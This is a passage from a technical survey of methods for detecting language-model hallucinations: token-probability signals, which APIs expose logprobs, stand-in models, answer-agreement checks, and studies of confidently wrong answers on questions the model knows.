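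Aparin and colleagues trace the problem to Whisper's internet training data, which could pair noise or music with unrelated text. A model trained on such pairs can learn to produce fluent sentences from noise and give them high probabilities. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that lowering the "no speech" threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 reduced the average hallucination rate on three sets of non-speech clips only from 47% to 46%.

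The built-in signals also did badly on real speech. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators check transcripts of 3,611 short clips from company earnings calls. They chose clips on which seven speech recognition models disagreed, so errors were unusually common. The large version of Whisper hallucinated in 24% of the clips. Ten phrases accounted for 59% of its hallucinations, and the most common hallucinated phrases across the seven models included "thank you" and "okay". Models may give such common phrases a high probability whatever the audio contains.

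In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on Whisper's average log probability, its "no speech" probability and its measure of repetition. The classifier's F1 score was only 0.24. Other results in the paper imply that about 15% of the test clips contained a hallucination, so flagging every clip would have scored about 0.26. F1 measures performance at a single threshold, so the signals may rank clips better than this score suggests. A detector that used Whisper's internal activations reached an F1 score of 0.62.

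### Highlighting code for programmers

Some tools show low probabilities to the user and let the user decide what to do about them. OpenAI's online playground, for example, had an option to highlight tokens by probability. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such highlights help programmers correct code.

Thirty employees of a large technology company each completed three short Python tasks. For each task, they had ten minutes to fix errors in code from OpenAI's Codex model. The code in one task had no highlights. In another, highlights marked every token with a probability below 0.694. In the third, they marked the tokens that other programmers had most often changed when correcting the same code. The researchers chose 0.694 so that both methods would highlight about the same amount of text.

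| Measure | No highlights | Low probability | Often edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | n/a | 26% | 65% |
| Other tokens that programmers changed | 21% | 19% | 13% |
| Usefulness of highlights, 1 to 7 | n/a | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no measurable benefit over showing no highlights. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant, and with 30 participants and a ten-minute limit, the study could have missed a small effect. The "often edited" highlights show that well-placed highlights can help, but they were based on edits by people who had already fixed the same code. A real product wouldn't have that information for new code.

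The low-probability highlights often marked places where the model could have continued in several acceptable ways, such as a new variable name or the start of a loop. Obvious errors were sometimes left unhighlighted. In one task, Codex had given the function the wrong name, failed to capitalise "True" and "False", and used "end" as a keyword, which Python doesn't have. None of these errors was highlighted. In another task, the only change needed to pass the tests was to delete an extra "0", but the highlights were on correct words such as "if" and "return". In the third task, one of the two errors was highlighted.

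A lower threshold would have removed some false alarms but could not have caught the missed errors, because Codex had given those tokens probabilities above 0.694.

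## Models that do not reveal their token probabilities

Vasconcelos and colleagues could highlight improbable code because OpenAI returned a probability for every token that Codex wrote. Many of the strongest current models compute these probabilities but return only text, so people outside the companies that develop them cannot use minimum token probability, claim-conditioned probability, first-token confidence or any other grey-box detector.

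### Who still provides logprobs

A developer using OpenAI's API requests logprobs by turning on a parameter. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* states that support for parameters varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write a chain of thought, most of it hidden from the user, before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, does not support logprobs.

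For the rest of the GPT-6 family, access to logprobs depends on "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs from a request unless the effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer the "none" option, which implies that they return logprobs with reasoning switched off, although OpenAI doesn't say so outright. GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't offer it. The changelog entry for the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, doesn't mention logprobs.

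OpenAI had a similar rule for earlier models. *Using GPT-5.2* says that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 accept the logprobs parameter only when the reasoning effort is "none", and that the original GPT-5 models reject it with an error. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, lists logprobs as unsupported for reasoning models and mentions no exception for "none".

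Google has also become more restrictive. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned no logprobs when Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Someone replied that this is intended and applies to all 3.X models. The thread doesn't show whether that person works for Google, and it doesn't cover Gemini 4. If the reply is right, developers can't apply the thresholds Dong recommended for Gemini in 2025 to the Gemini 3 models.

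Anthropic has traditionally offered no logprobs for its Claude models, so researchers have tested grey-box detectors on other companies' models.

| Model | Logprobs |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Not mentioned in the release notes |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently, with reasoning off |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 | With reasoning off |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | No |
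| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes, until OpenAI shuts them down on 14 January 2027 |
| Gemini 3 models | No, according to a forum reply |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to a user |
| Open-weight models hosted by DeepInfra | Yes |

Open-weight models are the main exception, because anyone who runs one can read the probability of every token in its vocabulary. Hosting companies usually provide less. DeepInfra, for example, returns the log probability of each generated token and of up to 20 alternatives.

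Bentegeac and colleagues got their best results on medical questions from GPT-4o, Goldshtein and colleagues tested GURI on GPT-4.1, and Pawar and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini. Because of the planned shutdowns, nobody will be able to repeat these tests through OpenAI's API after 14 January. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027.

### What partial access leaves out

HALT uses 20 alternatives and GURI uses ten, so both can work within a limit of 20. First-token confidence, as Gabriel and Wang defined it, needs 100, and LOS-Net takes 1,000. The limit may reduce performance only slightly, since LOS-Net did almost as well with ten.

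The effect on entropy depends on how much probability lies outside the returned tokens. If that share is $r$, then:

$$H = H_{\text{top}} + r\,H_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $H_{\text{top}}$ treats all the missing tokens as one, and $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy among the missing tokens after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. Suppose 1,000 equally likely tokens are missing, so that $H_{\text{rest}}$ is 6.9. The computed entropy is then too low by 0.07 if they hold 1% of the probability, and by 0.69 if they hold 10%. The error is therefore largest where the model is most uncertain. The concept mass computed from the visible tokens can also be too low, by up to $r$, because a rare surface form of the answer may be among the missing tokens.

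A model that samples its tokens at random may write one outside the 20 most probable. OpenAI's API has reported a logprob of −9999 in such cases instead of the real value. A single −9999 lowers the average logprob of a 50-token answer to about −200 and makes the minimum probability zero. A safer substitute is the logprob of the twentieth most probable token, since the written token can't be more probable than that.

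Logprobs can also be missing when a developer uses structured output, an option that forces a reply into a fixed format. In January 2026, a developer sent GPT-5.1 the message "Hello!" with reasoning off and posted the results on OpenAI's forum as *GPT-5.1/5.2*. The API returned nine logprobs for an ordinary reply and none for a structured one, while GPT-4.1 returned logprobs for structured replies too. This is only one user's test. The developer wanted the logprobs to gauge confidence in classification labels, a task for which developers often want structured output.

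Other failures affected only the alternative tokens. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, last active in March 2026, a user reported that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of the written token but produced a server error when asked for two or more candidates. The written tokens' logprobs would still have been enough to compute the minimum probability, but not the entropy. Another user later got 20 candidates from GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

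This may help explain why research teams have differed in whether they could get token probabilities from the same model. Pawar and colleagues obtained them from GPT-5.4, but a 2026 comparison using triplets of questions had to leave out probability methods for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 does have a "none" setting, according to a longer version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* that includes advice on earlier models.

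### Why companies might withhold them

OpenAI gives no reason when it tells developers to remove the parameter. One plausible reason is that probabilities reveal much more about a model than its text does. The probabilities of a written token and 20 alternatives show how the model ranked the options, not just which one it chose. A competitor could get more information per token by training a copy to match these probabilities than by training it to imitate the text.

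Limiting the number of alternatives doesn't necessarily prevent this. Finlayson, in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*, shows how to recover the missing probabilities if the API allows logit bias, an option that adds a chosen amount $b$ to a token's logit, and reports the probabilities after adding it. If $p'$ is the reported probability with the bias, the original probability is:

$$p = \frac{e^{-b}p'}{1 - p' + e^{-b}p'}$$

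For example, a token with a probability of 0.001 would probably be outside the top 20. Adding 5 to its logit raises its probability to 0.129, so the API would probably report it, and the formula converts 0.129 back to 0.001. This takes one request per token. Finlayson also gives a version that recovers several probabilities at once. With an API that reports 20 tokens, recovering the probabilities for a vocabulary of 100,000 would take 5,000 requests. A detector that needs only the probabilities of "St" and "Saint" would take far fewer.

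Full probabilities can also reveal a model's internal size, $d$, which many companies keep secret. The last layer of a typical language model turns a list of $d$ numbers into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Each set of logits contains perhaps 100,000 numbers, but all the sets the model can produce lie in a space of only $d$ dimensions, so someone who collects enough complete sets can work out $d$.

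These risks are real, but the idea that they explain any particular company's policy is conjecture. Another possible motive is protecting the hidden chain of thought. Microsoft warns that trying to extract the raw reasoning by unsupported means may violate its usage policy and lead to suspension, but it doesn't connect this rule to logprobs. Withholding logprobs may also be part of a wider simplification, because GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom randomness settings either. A reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* suggests, without giving evidence, that OpenAI had already been computing a separate, altered set of probabilities for users to hide information about special tokens.

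### Stand-in models and repeated answers

The user who started that thread had been using logprobs to estimate confidence in answers based on retrieved documents, and lost access to them when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. The two main substitutes are having another model assign probabilities to the finished text, and asking the original model again to check whether its answers agree.

Manakul and colleagues compared both with GPT-3's own probabilities on the 238 biographies that it had written. The stand-in was LLaMA 30B, an open-weight model. To measure agreement, they had GPT-3 write 20 more versions of each biography and then checked each original sentence against them in five ways:

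- **Similarity:** a small network measured how closely the sentence matched the most similar sentence in each version.
- **Questions:** a program wrote multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checked whether the other versions led to the same answers.
- **Word counts:** a program found the sentence's rarest word, judged by how often each word appeared across all the versions.
- **Contradiction:** an NLI model estimated whether each version contradicted the sentence.
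- **Prompting:** ChatGPT judged whether each version supported the sentence.

The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for finding sentences with errors and for finding accurate ones. The last column shows the correlation between a method's scores for whole biographies and the annotators' ratings. A positive value means that biographies the method scored as more suspect tended to be less accurate.

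| Method | Sentences with errors | Accurate sentences | Whole biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.730 | 0.270 | n/a |
| GPT-3, average negative logprob | 0.832 | 0.540 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3, least probable token | 0.875 | 0.505 | 0.58 |
| LLaMA, average negative logprob | 0.754 | 0.413 | 0.22 |
| LLaMA, least probable token | 0.740 | 0.311 | −0.23 |
| LLaMA, average entropy | 0.808 | 0.430 | 0.34 |
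| Agreement, similarity | 0.820 | 0.442 | 0.58 |
| Agreement, questions | 0.843 | 0.481 | 0.61 |
| Agreement, word counts | 0.856 | 0.585 | 0.65 |
| Agreement, contradiction | 0.925 | 0.661 | 0.74 |
| Agreement, prompting | 0.934 | 0.671 | 0.78 |

The lowest token probability from LLaMA, the stand-in model, was barely better than chance at finding errors. When whole biographies were compared, those with the least probable tokens tended to be more accurate. One possible explanation is that true biographies contain unusual names and details to which LLaMA gave low probabilities, while invented ones are more generic.

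Measuring agreement between versions of a biography worked better than using GPT-3's own probabilities if the method of comparing the versions was good. Even a method that only counted words was nearly as good at finding errors as using the probability of the least probable token, and it was better at finding accurate sentences. In effect, the word counts roughly estimate GPT-3's probabilities from its text. But the best method needed about 38,000 requests to ChatGPT, because it compared each of the 1,908 sentences with 20 versions of the biography.

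These results also came from a model that often invented different details each time. Agreement works less well when a model repeats its errors, as in Pawar and colleagues' tests.

### What a stand-in's surprise measures

A stand-in's probabilities depend on what it would have written. Let $p$ be the writer's probabilities for the next token and $q$ the stand-in's. The stand-in's average negative logprob on the writer's tokens is:

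$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i = H(p) + \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first term is the writer's entropy, which is the quantity a detector is meant to estimate. The second measures how much the two models differ, in style as well as knowledge.

In the Nabokov example, the writer gives "Saint" 0.64 and "St" 0.24. Suppose the stand-in gives "Saint" 0.24 and "St" 0.64, and gives Moscow and Paris the same probabilities as the writer does. Both models give the right city a probability of 0.88, and both have an entropy of 0.95. But the stand-in's average surprise at the writer's words is 1.34, because it gives a lower probability to the spelling the writer uses most. Manakul and colleagues explained LLaMA's results similarly, suggesting that a model with a different way of writing can give even common words a low probability. LLaMA's entropy may have worked better because it doesn't depend directly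 on whether GPT-3 chose the word that LLaMA rated most probable.

Detection can improve or worsen when the stand-in model has learned different facts from the writing model. If the writing model assigns high probability to the false claim that Nabokov was born in Moscow, its own probabilities will not reveal the error, but a stand-in that has learned the right city may assign "Moscow" a low probability. If the writing model correctly names an obscure village that is absent from the stand-in's training data, the detector will wrongly flag the name because the stand-in assigns it a low probability.

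### Four numbers from another model

Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, tried to make stand-ins more useful by training a classifier on their probabilities. They fed each finished text to a stand-in and computed four numbers:

1. The lowest probability of any written token.
2. The average probability of the written tokens.
3. The largest gap, at any position, between the stand-in's favourite token and the written one.
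4. The smallest gap, at any position, between the stand-in's most and least probable tokens.

They then trained two classifiers on these numbers, a logistic regression and a small neural network. They first tested the classifiers on HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated texts. Half of the summaries, answers to questions and dialogues were hallucinated, so guessing would be right half the time. The classifiers were trained on 10% of the examples and tested on the rest. The table shows the neural network's accuracy with six of the seven stand-ins, including when the stand-in wasn't given the document or question the text was based on.

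| Stand-in | Summaries | Summaries, text alone | Answers | Answers, text alone | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| BART | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| GPT-J | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 chat 7B | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

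The classifier reached an accuracy of 0.98 on summaries, while other researchers got 0.59 by asking ChatGPT to judge them. But with all six stand-ins, the classifier did better when the stand-in wasn't given the document. Without the document, nothing in a summary shows whether it is faithful, so the classifier must have used some other difference between the two groups. Quevedo and colleagues checked for leaks between their training and test data, found none, and concluded that the way the dataset was made had probably left a pattern in the probabilities. In HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated summaries and the correct ones came from an existing collection, so the classifier may have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style.

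Results on other datasets were less impressive. On general questions from users, the neural network was 81% accurate, but it put nearly every response in the larger class, which made up about 80% of the data. On True-False, a set of 6,084 short statements about subjects such as cities and animals, all the stand-ins did worse than an existing baseline. Quevedo and colleagues call this a major weakness. True-False has no source documents, so a classifier depends on the stand-in's probabilities to reflect facts about the world.

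The most useful test was HELM, a set of 3,582 sentences that six open models wrote to continue Wikipedia articles. Removing the preceding text lowered performance here, as it should. To test sentences from one model, the team trained the classifier on sentences from the other five. With the best stand-in for each model, the classifier had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT for four of the six models. It beat MIND, a detector that uses internal activations, for only one model. These comparisons are somewhat generous to the classifier because the best stand-in was chosen after seeing the results.

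Three of the models that wrote HELM's text also served as stand-ins, which allows a direct comparison with the writer's own probabilities. Of the seven stand-ins, OPT was the best at detecting errors in its own sentences, with an area of 0.864. Llama 2 chat 7B came second on its own sentences, at 0.644 compared with Gemma's 0.651, and GPT-J came last on its own, at 0.808 compared with 0.855 for Llama 2. A trained classifier can therefore detect errors as well from another model's probabilities as from the writer's, at least for small models writing encyclopedia text. Training can partly correct for differences in style, which a fixed formula can't do, but HaluEval shows that a classifier can easily learn the wrong pattern.

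### Whether access would be enough

Even if OpenAI returned logprobs for GPT-6 Astra's answers, they might say little about whether the answers were right. A reasoning model writes its answer $a$ after a chain of thought $c$, so the answer's overall probability for a question $x$ is an average over all the chains it might have written:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, c)$$

A logprob measures only the probability of the final answer given the one chain of thought that the model happened to write. If seven out of ten chains conclude that Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg and three conclude that he was born in Moscow, the model is wrong 30% of the time. But the final answer might have a probability of 0.99 in either case, because the model almost always repeats the conclusion its chain has reached, so this probability can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.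 Similarly, "Biden" has a high probability after "Joe" because the first name has already mostly determined the last.

The uncertainty is still in the chain, but it is harder to interpret there. A low-probability token may mark the point where the reasoning went wrong, or just a choice between two valid methods. A model may also make a mistake and correct it before answering, so the least probable token in a long chain could concern a claim the answer no longer depends on.

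Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model with published weights, on mathematics and science problems. Its certainty separated easy questions from hard ones but barely separated right from wrong answers to the same question. Full access to the model's probabilities could therefore help a developer decide which questions to send to a stronger model, but not which of several answers to trust. This result may not hold for other models, or for questions about names and dates, where a chain of thought may contribute less.

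Some OpenAI models return logprobs only when reasoning is switched off, but these logprobs are for a different answer, written without a chain of thought. Given OpenAI's rules, Pawar and colleagues' token scores for GPT-5.1 must have come from such answers, so they don't show how well token probabilities would work when the model reasons first.

Sampling complete responses captures the disagreement between chains and needs no logprobs. In the Nabokov example, ten responses would show the seven-to-three split. But the model must generate hidden reasoning again for each response. In an example from Microsoft, GPT-5 used 240 tokens to calculate the area of a circle, and 192 of them were hidden. Checking the 48-token visible answer with ten more samples would take about 2,400 tokens.

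## Wrong answers given with certainty when the model knows better

Even with full access to a model's probabilities, a detector that relies on them will miss any error to which the model gave a high probability. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) attributes most such errors to false information the model has learned. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, describe confident errors on questions the model can answer correctly. For example, when they asked the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, it answered "Scholastic Inc", the American publisher. When they added a child's request for help before the question, it answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99.

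The paper calls these errors CHOKE, short for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". An error counts as CHOKE if the model answers the question correctly and consistently when asked plainly, but gives a wrong answer with certainty in a slightly different setting. Its preprint gives results for base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches.

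### Testing what a model knows

To find out whether a model knew an answer, the team showed it three worked examples and had it answer the question six times. The model chose the most probable token at every step for one answer and sampled the other five at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a value below 1 makes the most likely tokens even more likely. The team counted the model as knowing the answer if all six attempts matched the dataset's answer exactly.

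A model can pass this test even when it gives a wrong answer considerable probability. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.84 and 0.16, so all five samples will be right 43% of the time. A small change to the prompt could then make the wrong answer the more probable one.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by a larger team that includes all five CHOKE researchers, provides some evidence that the test works. The study steered models towards right answers by adding a fixed set of numbers to their internal activations. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help only if the model already has the knowledge. It corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions that the models had answered correctly six times out of six, but 5% to 7% of errors on questions they had never answered correctly.

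### The child and the students

In the child setting, the question follows a plea from a child who wants help with the difficult parts of a school project. The other setting, Alice-Bob, describes two students preparing for a hard general-knowledge test. Half marks are enough to pass, and a guess is better than no answer. Alice, the smarter student, will ask the questions, and Bob will try his best to answer them. The text also contains deliberate spelling mistakes.

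For each model, the team asked up to 20,000 known questions in both settings. In the child setting, the base version of Llama got 643 TriviaQA questions wrong and 17,180 right. These counts exclude apparent errors that a program identified as probable synonyms or near-copies of the right answer. This filter removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors, depending on the model and dataset.

Errors in the Alice-Bob setting are hard to interpret. A language model continues text, and the text presents Bob as the weaker student. A wrong answer may therefore be a good prediction of what Bob would say, in which case its high probability doesn't conflict with the model's knowledge.

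### Deciding what counts as certain

The team measured certainty in three ways:

- **Probability:** the probability of the first token of the answer, after any opening words such as "The answer is".
- **Probability difference:** the gap between the two most probable tokens at that position.
- **Semantic entropy:** the spread of meanings among ten sampled answers, with a low value indicating certainty.

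In the Nabokov example, the first-token probability is 0.64 and the difference is 0.40 (0.64 − 0.24), even though both tokens begin the same answer.

An answer counts as certain if its score is above a threshold $T^*$. For a score $C$ that rises with certainty, the team chose the threshold that minimises the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \bigl(W(t) + R(t)\bigr)$$

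Here $W(t)$ is the number of wrong answers with $C > t$, and $R(t)$ is the number of right answers with $C < t$. Suppose five wrong answers have scores of 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.95, and five right answers have 0.50, 0.80, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99. The last two columns of the table show the results with ten right answers at each of those scores instead of one.

| Threshold | Wrong answers above | Right answers below, of 5 | Total | Right answers below, of 50 | Total |
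|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.45 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 20 | 21 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 |

When right and wrong answers are equal in number, the best threshold is 0.70, and one wrong answer in five counts as certain. When there are ten times as many right answers as wrong ones, putting right answers below the threshold matters more, so the best threshold falls to 0.45 and three wrong answers in five count as certain.

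Real data resemble the second case, since Llama gave about 27 right answers for every wrong one on TriviaQA. The team used equal numbers of right and wrong answers because this raises the threshold and makes CHOKE errors harder to find. With the natural ratio, their early results showed lower thresholds and more errors made with certainty.

However, "certain" is relative to the model. The preprint gives an example of a certain error from the base version of Gemma in which the first token had a probability of only 0.31.

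### How many errors were certain

Roughly 10% to 40% of the errors on known questions had certainty above the best threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure. Right answers were more certain than wrong ones on average, so probability still correlated with truth, but imperfectly. Raising the threshold would have excluded more errors but also more right answers, many of which had low certainty too.

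These percentages alone don't show that CHOKE is a distinct kind of error. Any threshold will misclassify some answers unless the score separates right from wrong answers perfectly. In Bentegeac and colleagues' study, 13% of GPT-4o's wrong answers to medical exam questions passed a threshold based on token probability, but the study didn't test whether the model knew the right answers.

Instruction tuning, which concentrates probability on fewer tokens, raised the certainty of errors. About a fifth of base Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A developer who reused the base model's threshold on the tuned model would therefore miss many more errors.

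Some of the answers counted as errors were not really wrong. In one of the preprint's six examples, Gemma had to name the measure of the number of different species in an area. The dataset's answer is "biodiversity", and Gemma's supposed hallucination was "species richness", the standard ecological term. In another, the question was who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. The dataset's answer is June Lockhart, from the 1960s series, but the tuned Gemma named Molly Parker, who played the role in the 2018 remake.

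Right answers mislabelled as wrong matter more for CHOKE than for errors in general, because a model is likely to be certain of a right answer. *HACK* reports a manual check of 40 answers marked wrong, one of which was essentially right. At that rate, 2.5% of all answers marked wrong would be right. If the model were certain of all of these, and of 20% of the answers marked wrong overall, mislabelled answers would make up an eighth of its certain errors. Mislabelling is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, although a sample of 40 is too small to be sure.

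### Whether the same errors recur

If certain errors were just noise, a change of setting should produce a different set of them. Simhi and colleagues therefore compared the certain errors in the child setting with those in the Alice-Bob setting, using Jaccard similarity. This is the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the similarity was 27.4%. Two sets of 100 errors that shared 43 questions would have about this similarity. To estimate the similarity expected by chance, the team repeatedly drew random sets of the same sizes from all the errors in each setting. Their average similarity was 3.6%, or about seven shared questions in two sets of 100.

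The overlap was above chance for all six models, both datasets and all three measures, and every difference was statistically significant. It ranged from 7% (3% expected by chance) to 36% (8% expected). It also remained above chance among only the questions that a model got wrong in both settings. For Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap among these questions was 47%, compared with 7% by chance.

But errors made with low certainty recurred too. The team compared the least certain errors in each setting, using sets of the same size. The table shows some TriviaQA results based on first-token probability.

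| Model | Chance | Least certain errors | Certain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 3.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 22.6% | 28.2% |
| Gemma | 3.5% | 18.9% | 23.0% |
| Llama, tuned | 7.3% | 10.4% | 19.4% |
| Mistral, tuned | 8.0% | 14.4% | 36.5% |
| Gemma, tuned | 8.1% | 19.4% | 35.7% |

For the base models, most of the overlap above chance also appears among the least certain errors, probably because a model's certainty depends partly on the question. A question that gets an uncertain answer in one setting tends to get an uncertain answer in the other. In the tuned models, high-certainty errors recurred about twice as often as uncertain ones, which is better evidence that high-certainty errors are unusual in some way. Either way, many high-certainty errors are reproducible and not accidents of a particular prompt.

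The team also found that the first token of a CHOKE answer was usually shorter than that of a low-certainty error, but did not determine why. A short token such as "St" can begin many answers, so it can have a high probability even when that probability is spread across many different answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared when the team measured certainty by semantic entropy, which compares complete answers.

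### Everyday prompts and larger models

*HACK* addresses the objection that the team chose the two settings to cause errors by testing 56 more ordinary prompts, including requests for help modelled on real chatbot conversations. Human raters judged these prompts to be neutral. With a subset of ten, the base models got 4% to 5% of known TriviaQA questions and 7% to 11% of known Natural Questions wrong. The Alice-Bob setting raised these rates only slightly, to 4% to 6% on TriviaQA and 9% to 14% on Natural Questions.

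In the test of knowledge, Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it answered "Arctic fox". The instruction may not have caused the mistake. These prompts contained one worked example, while the knowledge test used three, and this difference may explain some errors.

Across the 56 prompts, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions were made with certainty, close to the original range. *HACK* calls these errors "certainty misalignment" instead of CHOKE. The table shows the figures for Mistral.

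| Certainty measure | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, tuned | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | 17.6% | 22.4% | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Probability difference | 18.1% | 21.8% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 31.2% |

On Natural Questions, tuning raised the models' probabilities but reduced the share of high-certainty errors under both probability measures. This was possible because the team set a separate certainty threshold for each model. High-certainty errors also recurred across everyday prompts. On Natural Questions, the overlap was 26% to 41% when certainty was measured by first-token probability, compared with 5% to 14% expected by chance.

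CHOKE errors are nevertheless a small part of all errors. The figures in *HACK* imply that out of 1,000 TriviaQA questions, base Mistral would know the answers to about 646 and never get 318 right. With an everyday prompt, it would miss about 32 of the questions it knew, and it would be certain of about six of those wrong answers, which are the CHOKE errors. If it were also certain of just 2% of its answers to the 318 questions it never gets right, it would make about six more errors with certainty.

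Studies that don't test whether a model knows the right answer also find errors that the model appears certain about. According to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B gave the same output in all ten attempts for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. A detector that relies on differences between outputs would miss these errors whether or not the model could have answered correctly.

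The largest model in either CHOKE study was Gemma 2 27B, which is small by current standards. It gave wrong answers with about the same certainty as the 9B version, or slightly more. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports a related kind of error in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but it tests a model's knowledge differently. Neither CHOKE study tested a reasoning model, which might correct such an error before answering.

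### Rewording the question

*HACK* is the closest thing to a replication of the CHOKE study, but it isn't an independent one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, approached the same issue from the other direction. They began with questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, and asked each one again in up to 30 different wordings, with several instructions and sampling settings. If any attempt gave the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If all the attempts were wrong and none expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. (Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" almost in the opposite sense, for wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next.)

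With ten wordings, 62% to 64% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions. This is a much looser test of knowledge than six right answers out of six. Among the questions the models sometimes got right, the median share of wordings that produced the right answer was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. Some of these successes could be lucky guesses, since a model with a 5% chance of guessing right would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 40% of the time. Kim and colleagues did check whether the new wordings gave hints, and found that they barely changed the probability of the right answer on average.

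They then tested seven uncertainty-based detectors, none of which was a plain token-probability score. The detectors missed 36% of semantic illusions and 34% of confabulations, so errors on questions that a model could sometimes answer were about as hard to detect as other errors. When the prompt invited the models to say "I don't know", most confabulations became admissions of doubt, and the detectors missed half of the rest. The detectors still missed 36% of semantic illusions.

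### Attempts to catch or prevent these errors

In the CHOKE preprint, Simhi and colleagues tested three methods that withhold an answer when certainty is low. The methods measured certainty by first-token probability, by the average improbability of sampled answers, or by the number of different answers among the samples. All three let through a substantial share of errors on questions whose answers the model knew, and counting different answers did worst. The methods miss CHOKE errors partly by definition, because the team had selected those errors for their high certainty.

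*HACK* compares a wider range of methods by the share of errors made with certainty that they prevent, counting an error as prevented if the model withholds the answer. Prompts that told the model to reflect on its answer, or that used other wording meant to reduce hallucinations, did worst. Methods based on certainty did better, but their advantage was much smaller than on errors in general.

The best detector was a probe, a simple white-box detector trained on the model's internal activations, here from the 15th layer at the last token. It performed only slightly worse on certain errors than on other errors, which suggests that the activations contain information about the error that the output probabilities don't show. Increasing the share of certain errors in the probe's training examples to 65% improved on existing methods by 1% to 5%, but the probe still missed many certain errors.

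## When the right answer has probability but is not chosen

The CHOKE studies tested a model's knowledge by asking it the same question again in another setting. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues instead measured how much probability the model assigned to the right answer as it began a wrong one.

### Adding up the ways to begin an answer

Their measure, concept mass, is the total probability on all the first tokens that could begin the same answer:

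$$P_{\text{mass}}(t; c) = \sum_{v \in S_c} P(v \mid Q, y_{<t})$$

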